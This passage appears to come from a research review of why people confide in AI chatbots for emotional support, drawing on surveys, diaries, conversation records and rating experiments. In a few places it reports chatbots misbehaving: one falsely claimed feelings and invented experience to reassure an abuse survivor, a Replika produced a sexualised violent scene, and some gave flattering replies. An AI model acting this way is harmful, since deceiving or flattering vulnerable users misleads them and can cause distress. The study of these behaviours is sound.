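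The same surveys also leave out people who lack human help and don't use chatbots. If most people without access to therapy never think of asking a chatbot, then lack of access is a weak cause of chatbot use, however often users mention it. Gilbert writes that use may be particularly high among people who face barriers to care, such as isolation or a long wait for treatment, but that there is still little detailed evidence on who benefits or is harmed. To test whether lack of access leads people to use chatbots, researchers would need to compare use among otherwise similar people with and without access.

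### What would test the access explanation

Changes in waiting times allow one such comparison. Suppose the wait for talking therapy falls from 18 weeks to 4 in Leeds and stays the same in Bristol. Before the change, 40 percent of people referred for therapy in each city use a chatbot for emotional support every week. Afterwards, the share is 28 percent in Leeds and 36 percent in Bristol. Use in Leeds would probably have fallen by about 4 points anyway, as it did in Bristol, so the shorter wait would account for about 8 of the 12 points.

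Researchers would have to follow everyone referred for therapy, because those still waiting after the change would no longer be typical of the whole group. They would also need usage records and ratings of the chatbot from before and after the change. If use fell while the ratings stayed the same, lack of access would explain at least part of why people use chatbots they rate below human help.

Shorter waits would do little for someone who is afraid of being a burden. To test whether this fear leads people to use chatbots, researchers could ask the friends of half the participants to say, without waiting for a crisis, that they would be glad to hear from the participant when things go wrong. This would not make the friends easier to reach, so if chatbot use fell, the fear of burdening them must have been part of the reason participants used chatbots.

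An easier way to improve these surveys would be to ask users about the last time they turned to a chatbot, instead of their reasons in general. Researchers could ask whom they would most have liked to talk to, whether that person was available, and what stopped them from contacting that person. For example, someone who used a chatbot at night because a friend was asleep could say whether they would have called that friend during the day.

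## What users say in interviews, diaries and forum posts

Many people who confide in chatbots think a person would be better, and see no contradiction in this. In interviews, diaries and forum posts, they describe turning to the chatbot for some things and to people for others. These accounts come mostly from small groups of keen users, so they can't show how common each reason is. They are still useful for learning what someone meant by a survey answer, and whether the same person both values the chatbot and thinks a person would be better.

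### What convenience means

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in an online diary within a few hours of each of these conversations. They answered 12 questions about why they had started the conversation, how they felt and how far they trusted the replies, and could upload it. Volpato then interviewed each participant for 25 to 75 minutes. The study produced 92 diary entries and 75 transcripts.

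All 24 gave convenience as a reason. They could tell the chatbot a great deal about their situation and still get an immediate answer. It was available when people weren't, and they could type or speak to it, on a phone or a laptop, in different languages. Some also found it convenient not to have to bother friends and family who might not be interested, though this reason is about the social burden of asking. Some of the British users who told Mental Health UK's pollsters that they valued ease of access may also have meant that they didn't have to bother anyone.

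All 24 users said the chatbot gave them useful information suited to their situation, and 22 described feeling bad before a conversation and better during or after it. But the researchers had recruited frequent users and excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so the study probably missed people with worse experiences.

Some participants doubted that a chatbot could do what a therapist does. One, whom the paper calls Miran, said that AI "can't be used as an alternative to true therapy". Yet Miran had looked for a chatbot or a prompt that would respond like a psychotherapist. In one transcript, Miran worries about failing, and the chatbot asks what failing would mean. Miran answers "a bad degree", and the chatbot asks what that would mean. Miran's opinion and behaviour are consistent if the chatbot is a partial substitute for therapy, one Miran can use on an ordinary weekday.

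### How users came to trust a machine

Some participants were sceptical at first. One remembered seeing no point in sharing feelings with a robot, and nine had drifted into emotional conversations after using the chatbot for other things. Their trust grew as they tested it. Eleven checked its information, for instance against what a doctor had told them. Seventeen learned to shape its replies by adding background, giving feedback or rewriting their instructions. One participant, Xiam, wrote in a diary entry about feeling "a little bit of unseen" by the replies and considered setting the prompt aside. Xiam changed it instead, and in the next entry reported feeling more seen. Xiam would have answered a questionnaire about the chatbot differently depending on the day.

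Eleven participants trusted their chatbot, used it often and felt close to it. One of them, Leigh, said after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically", which is close to the definition of a habit.

Volpato and colleagues suggest that chatbots' warm and persuasive language discourages people from remembering that they are talking to a machine. The transcripts partly support this. The chatbot claimed to eight participants that it had feelings or was present with them. Another participant had cut off an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in that situation and that no abuser had found any of them, although it had no such experience.

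However, the interviews suggest that most participants had not forgotten they were talking to a machine. Twenty-two described the chatbot as a mixture of human and machine, and 21 said that they directed the conversation or judged the replies. One of them, Syrl, called it a friend, "maybe like, you know, best friend", but said in the same interview that it didn't understand what Syrl was trying to say. People may forget that the chatbot is a machine while they are talking to it and remember when an interviewer asks.

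### Preferring people and keeping the chatbot

For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 15 from each group. Most interviewees said that conversations felt real while they lasted, but that this seemed impossible when they thought about what the chatbot was. Answering a questionnaire makes people think about what the chatbot is in a way that talking to it doesn't, and this alone could lead them to rate it lower than their use of it would suggest.

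Nearly all the Replika interviewees said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, but many did not see why they had to choose. A 41-year-old woman who was isolated after a divorce said she didn't know what she would do if a future partner told her to give up her Replika. She called it "more like a complement than a competition". Another user, aged 25, would keep a human partner for excitement and unpredictability and an AI partner for stability.

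A man of 52 who considered himself married to his Replika found it easier to talk to than most people. He took it for walks in the park on his phone, but said this wasn't the same as walking with a person and holding hands. He would presumably rate it above people for conversation and below them for company, so a single overall score would do little to explain why he kept using it. A few users did not fit the pattern of rating chatbots below people. One man of 43 had stopped looking for human dates because his Replika gave him everything he needed.

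The survey also measured two kinds of trust. Replika users were much more willing than ChatGPT users to confide in their chatbot, for example by admitting their worst mistakes (5.74 against 4.03). The two groups had almost the same trust in their chatbot's competence, such as whether they would take its advice about school or work (4.56 and 4.49). The groups had chosen different products and differed in other ways, such as income and depression, but the result suggests that people can be readier to confide in a chatbot without thinking its advice is any better. Someone with a low opinion of the advice might still go back to confide.

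### Users' explanations

The explanations that people give for using a chatbot fall into roughly five kinds, and one person may give several.

Some people use a chatbot for problems that seem too small to take to anyone else. Chan and Tse (2026), in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, asked 69 Hong Kong pupils aged 13 to 17 to try a chatbot and write about whether they would open up to an AI therapist. Twenty-eight were against the idea and 18 in favour, but 16 said they would consider it for trivial matters, such as venting. One pupil wrote that talking to a chatbot "doesn't bother anyone", so people could discuss even trivial problems. The pupils were on a course about using AI responsibly and were not necessarily regular users, so their answers reflect attitudes more than use. Still, the answers show how someone could reject AI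 as a therapist and yet expect to use it for small problems.

Others use a chatbot to prepare for talking to someone, so valuing human support gives them a reason to use it. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed 5,370 Reddit posts and their comments from 11 forums, most of them about companion apps or religion. One Reddit user said that people with social anxiety could use chatbots to try out ways of talking and gain confidence for the first step towards real contact. A participant in the diary study talked to a partner using a method the chatbot had suggested, and said that things improved.

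A chatbot can also offer support between therapy sessions. One Reddit user saw a therapist only once every month or two and turned to AI when they needed to vent sooner. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) reports on interviews by the research institute Data Society in which some people described a panic attack at two in the morning, or spiralling thoughts when no friends were awake. They needed help within minutes, which even weekly therapy would not provide.

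People also like having no obligations to the chatbot. One of Vecchione's interviewees didn't want to be "the friend who's always complaining". A Replika user liked being able to change the subject abruptly without causing offence, and a ChatGPT user said that no human would tolerate someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. Huang and colleagues argue that this freedom from consequences attracts people as much as constant availability does, but their study can't establish that because they did not count how often people gave each reason.

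Finally, users have control over the reply. Huang and colleagues write that people prompt, reload and steer a chatbot until its answers match what they want. In their clearest example, someone whose chatting had begun to interfere with work told a favourite character to hold them to account, and it then encouraged them to stop and get back to work. A woman of 50 in the study by Manoli and colleagues erased an exchange from her Replika's memory. During a conversation about unconditional love, she had asked whether it should recommend that she delete the app, and it answered that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged forgiveness before erasing the exchange.

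A user who can reload a chatbot's replies may find it worth using even if she rates most of them poor. Suppose that only one reply in three suits her. If she asks three times and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one good reply is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. In practice, replies to the same message tend to be alike, so the benefit would be smaller. She may also keep the reply she hoped to hear, whether or not it is good advice.

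The explanations differ in what might lead people to use chatbots less. The last column of the table is inference, since none of these researchers tested it.

| Explanation | What the chatbot provides | What might reduce use |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is small | Somewhere to take worries that seem too minor for a person | Friends who say they want to hear about minor worries |
| Preparation for talking to someone | A place to rehearse | Growing confidence with people |
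| Filling time between sessions | Help on days without a therapist | More frequent sessions, or a therapist on call |
| No debt owed | Attention that the user need not return | Probably little, since most friends expect some attention back |
| Control over the reply | Answers that the user can redo, redirect or erase | Probably nothing that another person could offer |

Of the reasons users give, only the time between sessions depends mainly on the supply of professional help. This agrees with the surveys in which people cited social reasons for using chatbots at least as often as cost or delay.

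The Reddit posts are the weakest of these sources. Huang and colleagues paraphrased them to protect the writers, so the published wording is not the users' own. They also judged more than 90% of the roughly 5,800 posts they collected to be relevant, which is surprisingly high given that the collection included general forums about Christianity, Islam and Buddhism.

### Complaints from people who keep using chatbots

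One Reddit user cried to an AI character while depressed and found it comforting, until it switched to generic crisis messages. These felt impersonal and made things worse, but the user still valued having somewhere to confide. In the diary study, the chatbots' messages averaged 266 words, compared with 38 for the participants' messages. Some participants disliked the long lists of advice, and one found them too overwhelming to take in.

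Users mentioned chatbots' forgetting less than one might expect. Volpato and colleagues reported only themes that applied to at least six participants, and forgetting was not among them. They cite an earlier study of people with social anxiety, in which the chatbot's lack of long-term memory limited trust among those with milder symptoms. One Replika user, a 40-year-old woman, backed up her conversations at least once a month to protect the chatbot's memories. For the woman who erased the conversation about a holiday, being able to make the chatbot forget was an advantage.

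Half the participants in the diary study worried about flattery, dependence or isolation. The researchers found strongly agreeable replies in only six people's transcripts, but participants chose which conversations to upload, and their worries were not only about flattery. A Reddit user who said a chatbot had made them more emotionally aware also warned against letting an algorithm become a "yes man".

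Thirteen of the 24 participants had concerns about misleading or inappropriate replies. They may have kept using the chatbot because they treated its replies as suggestions to weigh. Xiam described the replies as one piece of information among others. A wrong answer matters less to someone who didn't plan to rely on it, but this protects people only from mistakes they notice, and some participants worried about mistakes they wouldn't notice.

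People can also blame a bad experience on something other than the chatbot they are attached to. The woman who backed up her conversations had nightmares for several days after her Replika produced a scene of sexualised violence that she couldn't stop. She blamed the scene on programming that the Replika didn't control, so her opinion of the software could fall without making her want to leave.

Vecchione found that knowing about the risks of chatbots was separate from caring about them. Some interviewees knew little about how chatbots worked or used their data but worried about privacy. Others knew a good deal and accepted the risks in order to use them. Others were concerned but felt powerless, and one said, "There's nothing I can do about it." Some used the chatbot heavily despite their concerns. This early report doesn't give the number of interviewees, and the risks it discusses are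 largely about privacy and ethics. Using a chatbot despite those risks is different from using one despite poor support, because someone can dislike what a company does with her data and still think highly of the comfort she gets.

### Emotional support that people don't count

People may also use chatbots for emotional support more than their questionnaire answers suggest. Juan Pablo Duque Parra and Alejandro Santes Ortega examined this among students in *Symmetries and asymmetries between attitudes and interaction*. According to *Symmetries & Asymmetries in LLM Emotional Engagement*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, 285 people averaged 2.47 out of 5 on a scale of attitudes to emotional uses of AI. The researchers also held 35 interviews, in which people described asking AI for help with their feelings.

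The researchers sorted the responses about emotional use into three levels. Sixty percent were about getting advice on a particular situation, 23 percent about confirming a feeling or an interpretation, and 17 percent about treating the AI as something that understood the user or kept them company. These are shares of responses, so they don't show how many people reached each level. The researchers conclude that attitudes alone don't explain whether people use AI emotionally or how involved they become.

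The people who gave low scores may still have described themselves accurately. One person said, "Once, I asked it something personal", and described wanting to know how to cope when feeling very bad. Someone who has done this once could reasonably give a low score. A minority of enthusiasts may also account for much of the emotional use, even though the average score is low.

Still, some people probably don't count what they do as emotional support. Some of the people Vecchione describes saw their use as mindful journaling, not therapy. In the diary study, one group of participants sent no more than two short messages per conversation, much as they would search the web. They had joined a study of emotional support, so they recognized their use as that, but other people might call the same thing looking something up. The woman who asked ChatGPT about the quarrel with her sister might say she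 had only wanted advice. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which is about knowledge work, argues that people are partly unaware of the tension between AI as a tool and AI as something they relate to. If that also applies to personal conversations, asking people to be honest would not be enough to get an accurate answer.

Other users know they are turning to a chatbot for emotional support but would rather not say so. Thirteen of the 24 diary participants mentioned stigma or conflict with others over their use. Leigh sometimes felt stupid telling a robot about feelings and imagined how embarrassing it would be if other people saw. A 32-year-old Replika user would not have felt comfortable telling his family and friends because he expected them to think he was crazy.

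These two kinds of under-reporting would distort the rating–intention gap in opposite directions. A woman who thinks of her nightly chats as journaling may say that AI is no good for emotional support and that she doesn't use it for that. Her answers are consistent, so the survey doesn't capture the gap between her rating and her behaviour. A man who is embarrassed may rate the chatbot lower than he thinks it deserves but admit that he will use it again, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Pollsters could reduce the first problem by asking about specific acts, such as whether someone has told a chatbot about an argument in the past month, instead of whether they use AI for emotional support.

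## What conversation records show about actual use

Chatbot companies keep records of people's conversations, so researchers could ask people whether they intend to keep confiding in a chatbot and then check whether they did.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) matched the survey answers of about 400 ChatGPT users to records of their voice conversations. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection in a larger share of their conversations, so what people said about the chatbot was somewhat related to how they used it. But the survey didn't ask about their plans, so the study can't show whether people who intend to come back do so.

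### How software sorts conversations

To protect privacy, researchers at these companies have a language model read and sort the conversations. OpenAI samples 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month. The model reads each message along with what came before it and picks one topic from a list. One topic is "relationships and personal reflection", but the list also includes how-to advice, self-care and personal writing. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister asks for help wording an apology, the model may well classify her message as writing, even if the reply comforts her.

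Anthropic has Claude read whole conversations, answer set questions about each one and group similar answers. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists several weaknesses of this method. Each conversation goes into one group, although about a tenth of them cover several topics. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing is wrong. An early check found that about 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description, but the check covered only topics, not judgments about how users felt.

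That last weakness matters for research on emotional support. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Researchers at Oxford found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, but the researchers relied on Claude to judge both its own warmth and how positive people were. Anthropic also withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

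Even if conversations were sorted perfectly, the records would cover only half of the rating–intention gap. They can show that someone confided in a chatbot at one in the morning, but usually not whether she would rather have talked to a friend.

### How much use is emotional

Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) counted "affective conversations". Anthropic defines these as personal exchanges that people enter for emotional or psychological reasons, including interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic role play. The nearest ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's 2025 study of its users, summarised in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted people who asked what to do in their own lives,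 about anything from a crush to credit card debt.

| Kind of use | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: relationships and personal reflection | 2025 study | 1.9% of messages | United Nations University |
| ChatGPT: games and role play | 2025 study | 0.4% of messages | United Nations University |
| Claude: affective conversations | Spring 2025 | 2.9% of conversations | *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* |
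| Claude: companionship and role play | Spring 2025 | Under 0.5% of conversations | *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* |
| Claude: personal guidance | March–April 2026 | About 6% of conversations | Anthropic |

Guidance conversations made up 6 percent of all Claude conversations, but that doesn't mean emotional use has doubled. Just over half of them were about health or careers, and 12 percent (about 0.7 percent of all conversations) were about relationships. Some people asking about a job were probably upset and others just wanted advice, and the category doesn't separate them.

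OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives a larger figure, 11 percent of messages, for "expressing". This category doesn't measure emotional support either, because it includes play and leaves out distress phrased as a question, such as "Why does my sister always do this?"

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the company's figures to September 2026. But the guide to the first release shows that the public data combine relationships and personal reflection with small talk, games and role play, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the 1.9 percent has changed.

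Outside researchers can't easily check the companies' figures. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which has pooled 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people agreed to share between 2023 and 2025. This is a useful start, but people who agree to share may hold back their most private conversations.

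### Why a small share can involve many people

Shi and colleagues cite figures in which a quarter of users have turned to AI for emotional support but only 3 percent of conversations are emotional. Both figures can be true. For example, if 100 people each have 200 conversations with a chatbot in a year, they have 20,000 in all. If five of them have 100 emotional conversations each, twenty have five each, and the rest have none, the total is 600. That is 3 percent of all conversations, but 25 people have had at least one emotional conversation.

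In this example, five people account for five-sixths of the emotional conversations. Real use also seems to be concentrated. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode in late 2024, using software to detect 25 signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or using pet names. Most users showed most of these signs in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. The signs are probably rarer still among users in general, because they were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones.

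OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of emotional attachment to ChatGPT also differ depending on whether one counts people or messages. The technology news site DIGIT reports that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of attachment, compared with 0.03 percent of messages. If those users sent as many messages on average as other users, about one in five of their messages showed such signs. The newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

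Most people who have confided in a chatbot may do it only a few times a year, even if they say in surveys that they intend to continue.

### What Character.AI users say and do

People's descriptions of their own use can also be misleading. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

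When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8 percent of those surveyed chose companionship. But when they described their relationship with a chatbot in their own words, 51.0 percent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Part of the difference arises because the first question allowed only one answer. Someone who uses Character.AI mostly for fun can truthfully choose entertainment and still think of a character as a friend.

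The chat histories differ even more from the reasons people gave for using chatbots. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3 percent of the histories, and in almost the same share (80.1 percent) among people who said they mainly used chatbots for entertainment.

The paper describes the 80.3 percent as a share of sessions, but it is probably a share of people. All six topic percentages in the paper match whole numbers out of 244, which is close to the number of donors. If it is a share of people, it could be this high even if few sessions involved support. Donors gave about 20 sessions each, so if 8 percent of sessions involved support and those sessions were spread randomly among donors, about 81 percent of donors would have had at least one.

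The category is also broad enough to include sharing everyday experiences and asking for health advice. A user writing a scene about a grieving knight might seem to be looking for comfort, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companionship on Character.AI is part of a story.

Two other figures in the paper can't both be right. It reports that 92.9 percent of donors had at least one companionship conversation, which leaves about 17 with none. It also reports that only 47.8 percent of donors who hadn't named companionship as their main use had one. That would leave at least 54 donors with none, even if everyone in the survey who named companionship had donated their chats.

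People with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main use. Their donated chats did not show a larger share of companionship conversations, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Isolated people may be more willing to say that they use a chatbot for company, so surveys could exaggerate how much more they do this than others.

People who named companionship as their main use of chatbots tended to have lower well-being, while people who used chatbots more intensively in general tended to have higher well-being. The causes are unclear, but these patterns suggest that how often people use a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

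### Support that begins as something else

Some people may get emotional support from a chatbot without deciding to look for it. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, published in June 2026, Shi and colleagues argue that this is how it usually happens. Someone who asks for help with an apology to a partner might mention feeling guilty, find the reply comforting and think of the chatbot the next time something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, which can begin with a shared task and become personal later.

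If they are right, a person can keep getting emotional support from a chatbot just by continuing to use it for emails. Thinking that it is a poor substitute for a friend wouldn't stop her, because she doesn't open it looking for a friend. She might also say in a survey that she doesn't intend to use a chatbot for support and then do so the same week. This would be the opposite of the problem researchers usually worry about, which is that people do less than they intend.

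Some evidence supports the first step. Shi and colleagues cite *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which found that many users of a Reddit forum about AI companions hadn't set out to find one. Nine of the 24 people in the diary study by Volpato and colleagues had drifted into emotional conversations after using a chatbot for other things. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. But those people had come to discuss something personal, so Anthropic's finding doesn't show that ordinary tasks lead to emotional support.

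The claim that support "typically emerges incidentally" goes beyond this evidence. A forum about AI companions attracts people who ended up with one, so it can't show how often a request for help with an email leads to anything personal. The survey and platform figures that Shi and colleagues cite measure how common emotional support is, but not how it begins. Their example of the apology to a partner is hypothetical. They also suggest that a good experience with a chatbot draws people back more strongly than a good experience with a person, because the chatbot is always available, but they don't compare the two, so this is conjecture. The month-long trial with OpenAI provides better evidence for their claim that such experiences change whom people prefer to talk to.

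Conversation records could test Shi and colleagues' claim that emotional support usually begins with a request for help with some other task. Researchers could take a sample of emotional conversations and use software to label the first message separately from the later ones. The claim would hold if 70 percent of the conversations began with such a request, but if only 10 percent did, most people would be opening the chatbot with something personal already in mind.

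### How many people come back

The best way to check stated intentions would be to count how many people who confide in a chatbot one month do so again in later months, but the return figures that OpenAI publishes combine all uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If conversations about other tasks often lead to emotional support, this growth creates more opportunities for that to happen.

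The average number of messages per person can rise even when many people stop using a chatbot. Suppose ten people each send 10 messages a day at first. Six months later, five have stopped and the other five send 30 each. The average across the original ten has risen from 10 to 15. OpenAI left out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after they signed up, and it doesn't say how many people stopped later.

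Stamatis and colleagues studied users of Ash, an emotional support chatbot, and found that half had 12 sessions or fewer. A count of sessions doesn't show whether someone used the app for two weeks or came back to it over a year. People who quit early were probably also less likely to answer the survey.

Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with signs of emotion stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. This suggests that most heavy users don't become steadily more emotional in their use, but it doesn't show how many stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

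These figures are hard to compare with the high intentions in surveys, partly because many people intend to use a chatbot only when they need support. Suppose 100 people say this, and over the next three months 60 of them have a bad night and 45 of those open the chatbot. Only 45 percent of the whole group have returned, but 75 percent of those who needed support did what they had intended. To distinguish people who did not need support from those who needed it but did not open the chatbot, researchers would need to combine usage records with a short diary in which people note when they were upset and whom, if anyone, they turned to.

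## Experiments in which people rate or choose human and AI support

When people rate short messages of comfort, usually without knowing who wrote them, they tend to score AI's messages above human ones. This complicates the idea that people keep going back to support they think is poor. Survey respondents give their opinion of chatbots in general, while participants in these experiments rate a particular reply, so the same person can think little of chatbots and still find a reply from one comforting.

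### Rating short replies

Desmond Ong and colleagues review this research in *AI-Generated Empathy*, which draws on *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. All 19 comparisons favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, as Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. (Shi and colleagues cite 0.55, from an earlier version of the review.) In medical research, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reports that chatbots seemed more empathic than health professionals in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both exceptions involved dermatologists.

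Human experts don't necessarily compare better with AI than non-experts do. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read replies meant to support someone after verbal harassment. They felt more heard by AI than by human experts (Cohen's *d* of 0.82) or by people without expertise (0.66). They also felt much more able to cope after reading AI's replies. The experts' replies did no better than the non-experts' on coping and were followed by lower reported well-being.

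The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with a total of 1,233 people. The situations were everyday upsets, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The supportive messages came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or other people, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. Participants found AI more supportive than humans in situations involving anger or fear, and equally supportive in those involving sadness.

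Practical advice mattered most in these studies. Adding or removing a phrase such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference, but specific steps, such as a breathing technique, helped regardless of who suggested them. Sarah Walker, one of the researchers, points out that a friend who suggests a walk may also come along. A rating of the written message wouldn't include the benefit of that company.

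Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the wording of the replies. In their first study, three AI models and a group of hired writers with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters again preferred the AI replies, though the human ones were at least as long on average, so length doesn't explain the result. About nine in ten AI replies followed a formula of restating the person's problem and saying that the feelings made sense, then giving advice or information. Among the human replies, 61 percent did. No AI reply claimed a similar experience, but 17 percent of the hired writers' replies did, as did 68 percent of the popular Reddit comments in a second study.

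People can rate formulaic replies highly when they read only a few, but they may think less of them after confiding in a chatbot fifty times. That might be why users in surveys complain of generic replies while raters in experiments score similar replies highly, but these studies were too short to test this explanation.

The human support in these experiments is also weaker than it sounds, because most of the writers were strangers who sent one message and couldn't ask a question first. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which offering people incentives to write better replies did not narrow the gap, so low effort probably doesn't explain it.

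### What changes when people know the source

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 people to find out how much the source matters when the reply stays the same. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants wrote about an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI. The researchers told half of them that another person had written it. Those who believed this found the reply more empathic than those who knew it came from an AI.

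Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the experiments with a newer AI model. In Zhao's statistical output, 272 people rated replies labeled as human 9.2 out of 10 on average and replies labeled as AI 8.5. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. People rated replies slightly lower when told they came from AI, but still scored them highly.

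The size of this effect depends on what the reply offers. When Rubin and colleagues had the AI focus on showing that it understood, people rated the reply almost the same whether they believed it came from a human or an AI. The label mattered more when the reply claimed to share their feelings or to care about them. Zhao found a similar pattern. Someone may therefore lose little by knowing that she is talking to a machine if she wants help seeing why her sister was angry, but more if she wants somebody to care that she is upset.

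People tend to prefer answers written by AI, but they rate an answer lower when they think AI wrote it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* measured both effects by using physicians' and ChatGPT's answers from an online forum and varying who people thought had written them. People rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathic regardless of who they thought had written them. They also rated answers as more empathic when they thought a physician had written them, regardless of who actually had. They gave the highest scores to ChatGPT's answers that they thought a physician had written.

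Outside the laboratory, people usually know when they are using a chatbot, so the most useful comparison is between AI and human text that is truthfully labelled. In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. Without labels, the AI advice averaged 4.08 for quality and the human advice 3.60. With truthful labels, the averages were 3.91 and 3.64, so the AI advice's lead fell from 0.48 to 0.27. Truthfully labelled human advice scored higher than labelled AI advice, by 3.46 to 3.23, on whether the writer seemed to have felt similar emotions.

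The effect of the labels is uncertain because none of the differences passed the strict statistical test that Festor and colleagues set. The labels may also have been easy to overlook, since nearly a third of the original participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions. But the differences were in the same direction as in the other experiments, and AI kept part of its lead in quality even with truthful labels. Ovsyannikova and colleagues likewise found that when raters knew who had written the replies to other people's problems, they preferred the AI's.

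This may explain part of the low ratings in surveys. A question about "AI" or "a chatbot" gives people the label but no actual reply to judge, so their answers reflect what they think of machines as a source of comfort. When the woman thinks about her conversation with ChatGPT, she may remember a particular reply that calmed her. She could intend to return because of that memory and still give AI a low rating because of the label.

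### Waiting for a human reply

Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one. Nautilus magazine reports that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for the human reply, while the other 60 percent took the chatbot's. However, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the waits as days or weeks. Those who waited expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more, while those who took the AI reply mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

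Some people even chose to wait for a human who would read what they had written but not reply. They seem to have wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which a chatbot can't offer however well it writes. They can't have been waiting for better wording or advice, since they would get no reply.

This choice resembles the one the woman faces at one in the morning. But the participants were describing something that had already happened, so a delay may have mattered very little to them. Someone who can't sleep needs comfort that night, and a reply in two weeks would hardly help her, so more people would probably take the chatbot in her position. But her friend will be awake in seven hours, and many people who wouldn't wait two years might wait until then.

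### Choosing people but rating AI higher

Wenger and colleagues let people choose between human and AI support, with the same wait for either. In their first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI". They read a reply that really came from the chosen source, rated it and went on to the next situation.

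In the fourth study, people wrote about six of their own experiences and chose a human or AI to reply to each. The researchers then got a real reply to one experience for which the person had chosen a human and to one for which they had chosen AI. People who had chosen the same source every time received only one reply.

| Study | People | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead, out of 7 |
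|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online adults | Imagined, all painful | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined, all painful | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined, half happy | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online adults | Their own | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The lead is for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. This is the rating–intention gap in reverse.

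The preference for humans was consistent but weak. In the second study, 69 percent of people chose the human deck more often than the AI deck, 16 percent did the opposite and 14 percent chose each equally often. These figures are close to the 69, 18 and 14 percent expected if every participant had picked at random with a 57.8 percent chance of choosing the human deck each time. So there is little sign that the students split into one group that preferred people and another that preferred AI. Most probably tried both, perhaps out of curiosity, and chose the human deck slightly more often. People differed more from one another when they chose for their own experiences.

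Not knowing how well AI writes can't fully explain why people preferred human support. People in the first three studies chose between human and AI replies 16 or 20 times, and most read and rated AI replies as they went. They seem to have wanted something from a human that the ratings of empathy and comfort didn't capture. Wenger and colleagues also asked how connected people felt to the writer and how authentic the reply seemed. AI did not reliably score higher than the better human writers on these questions.

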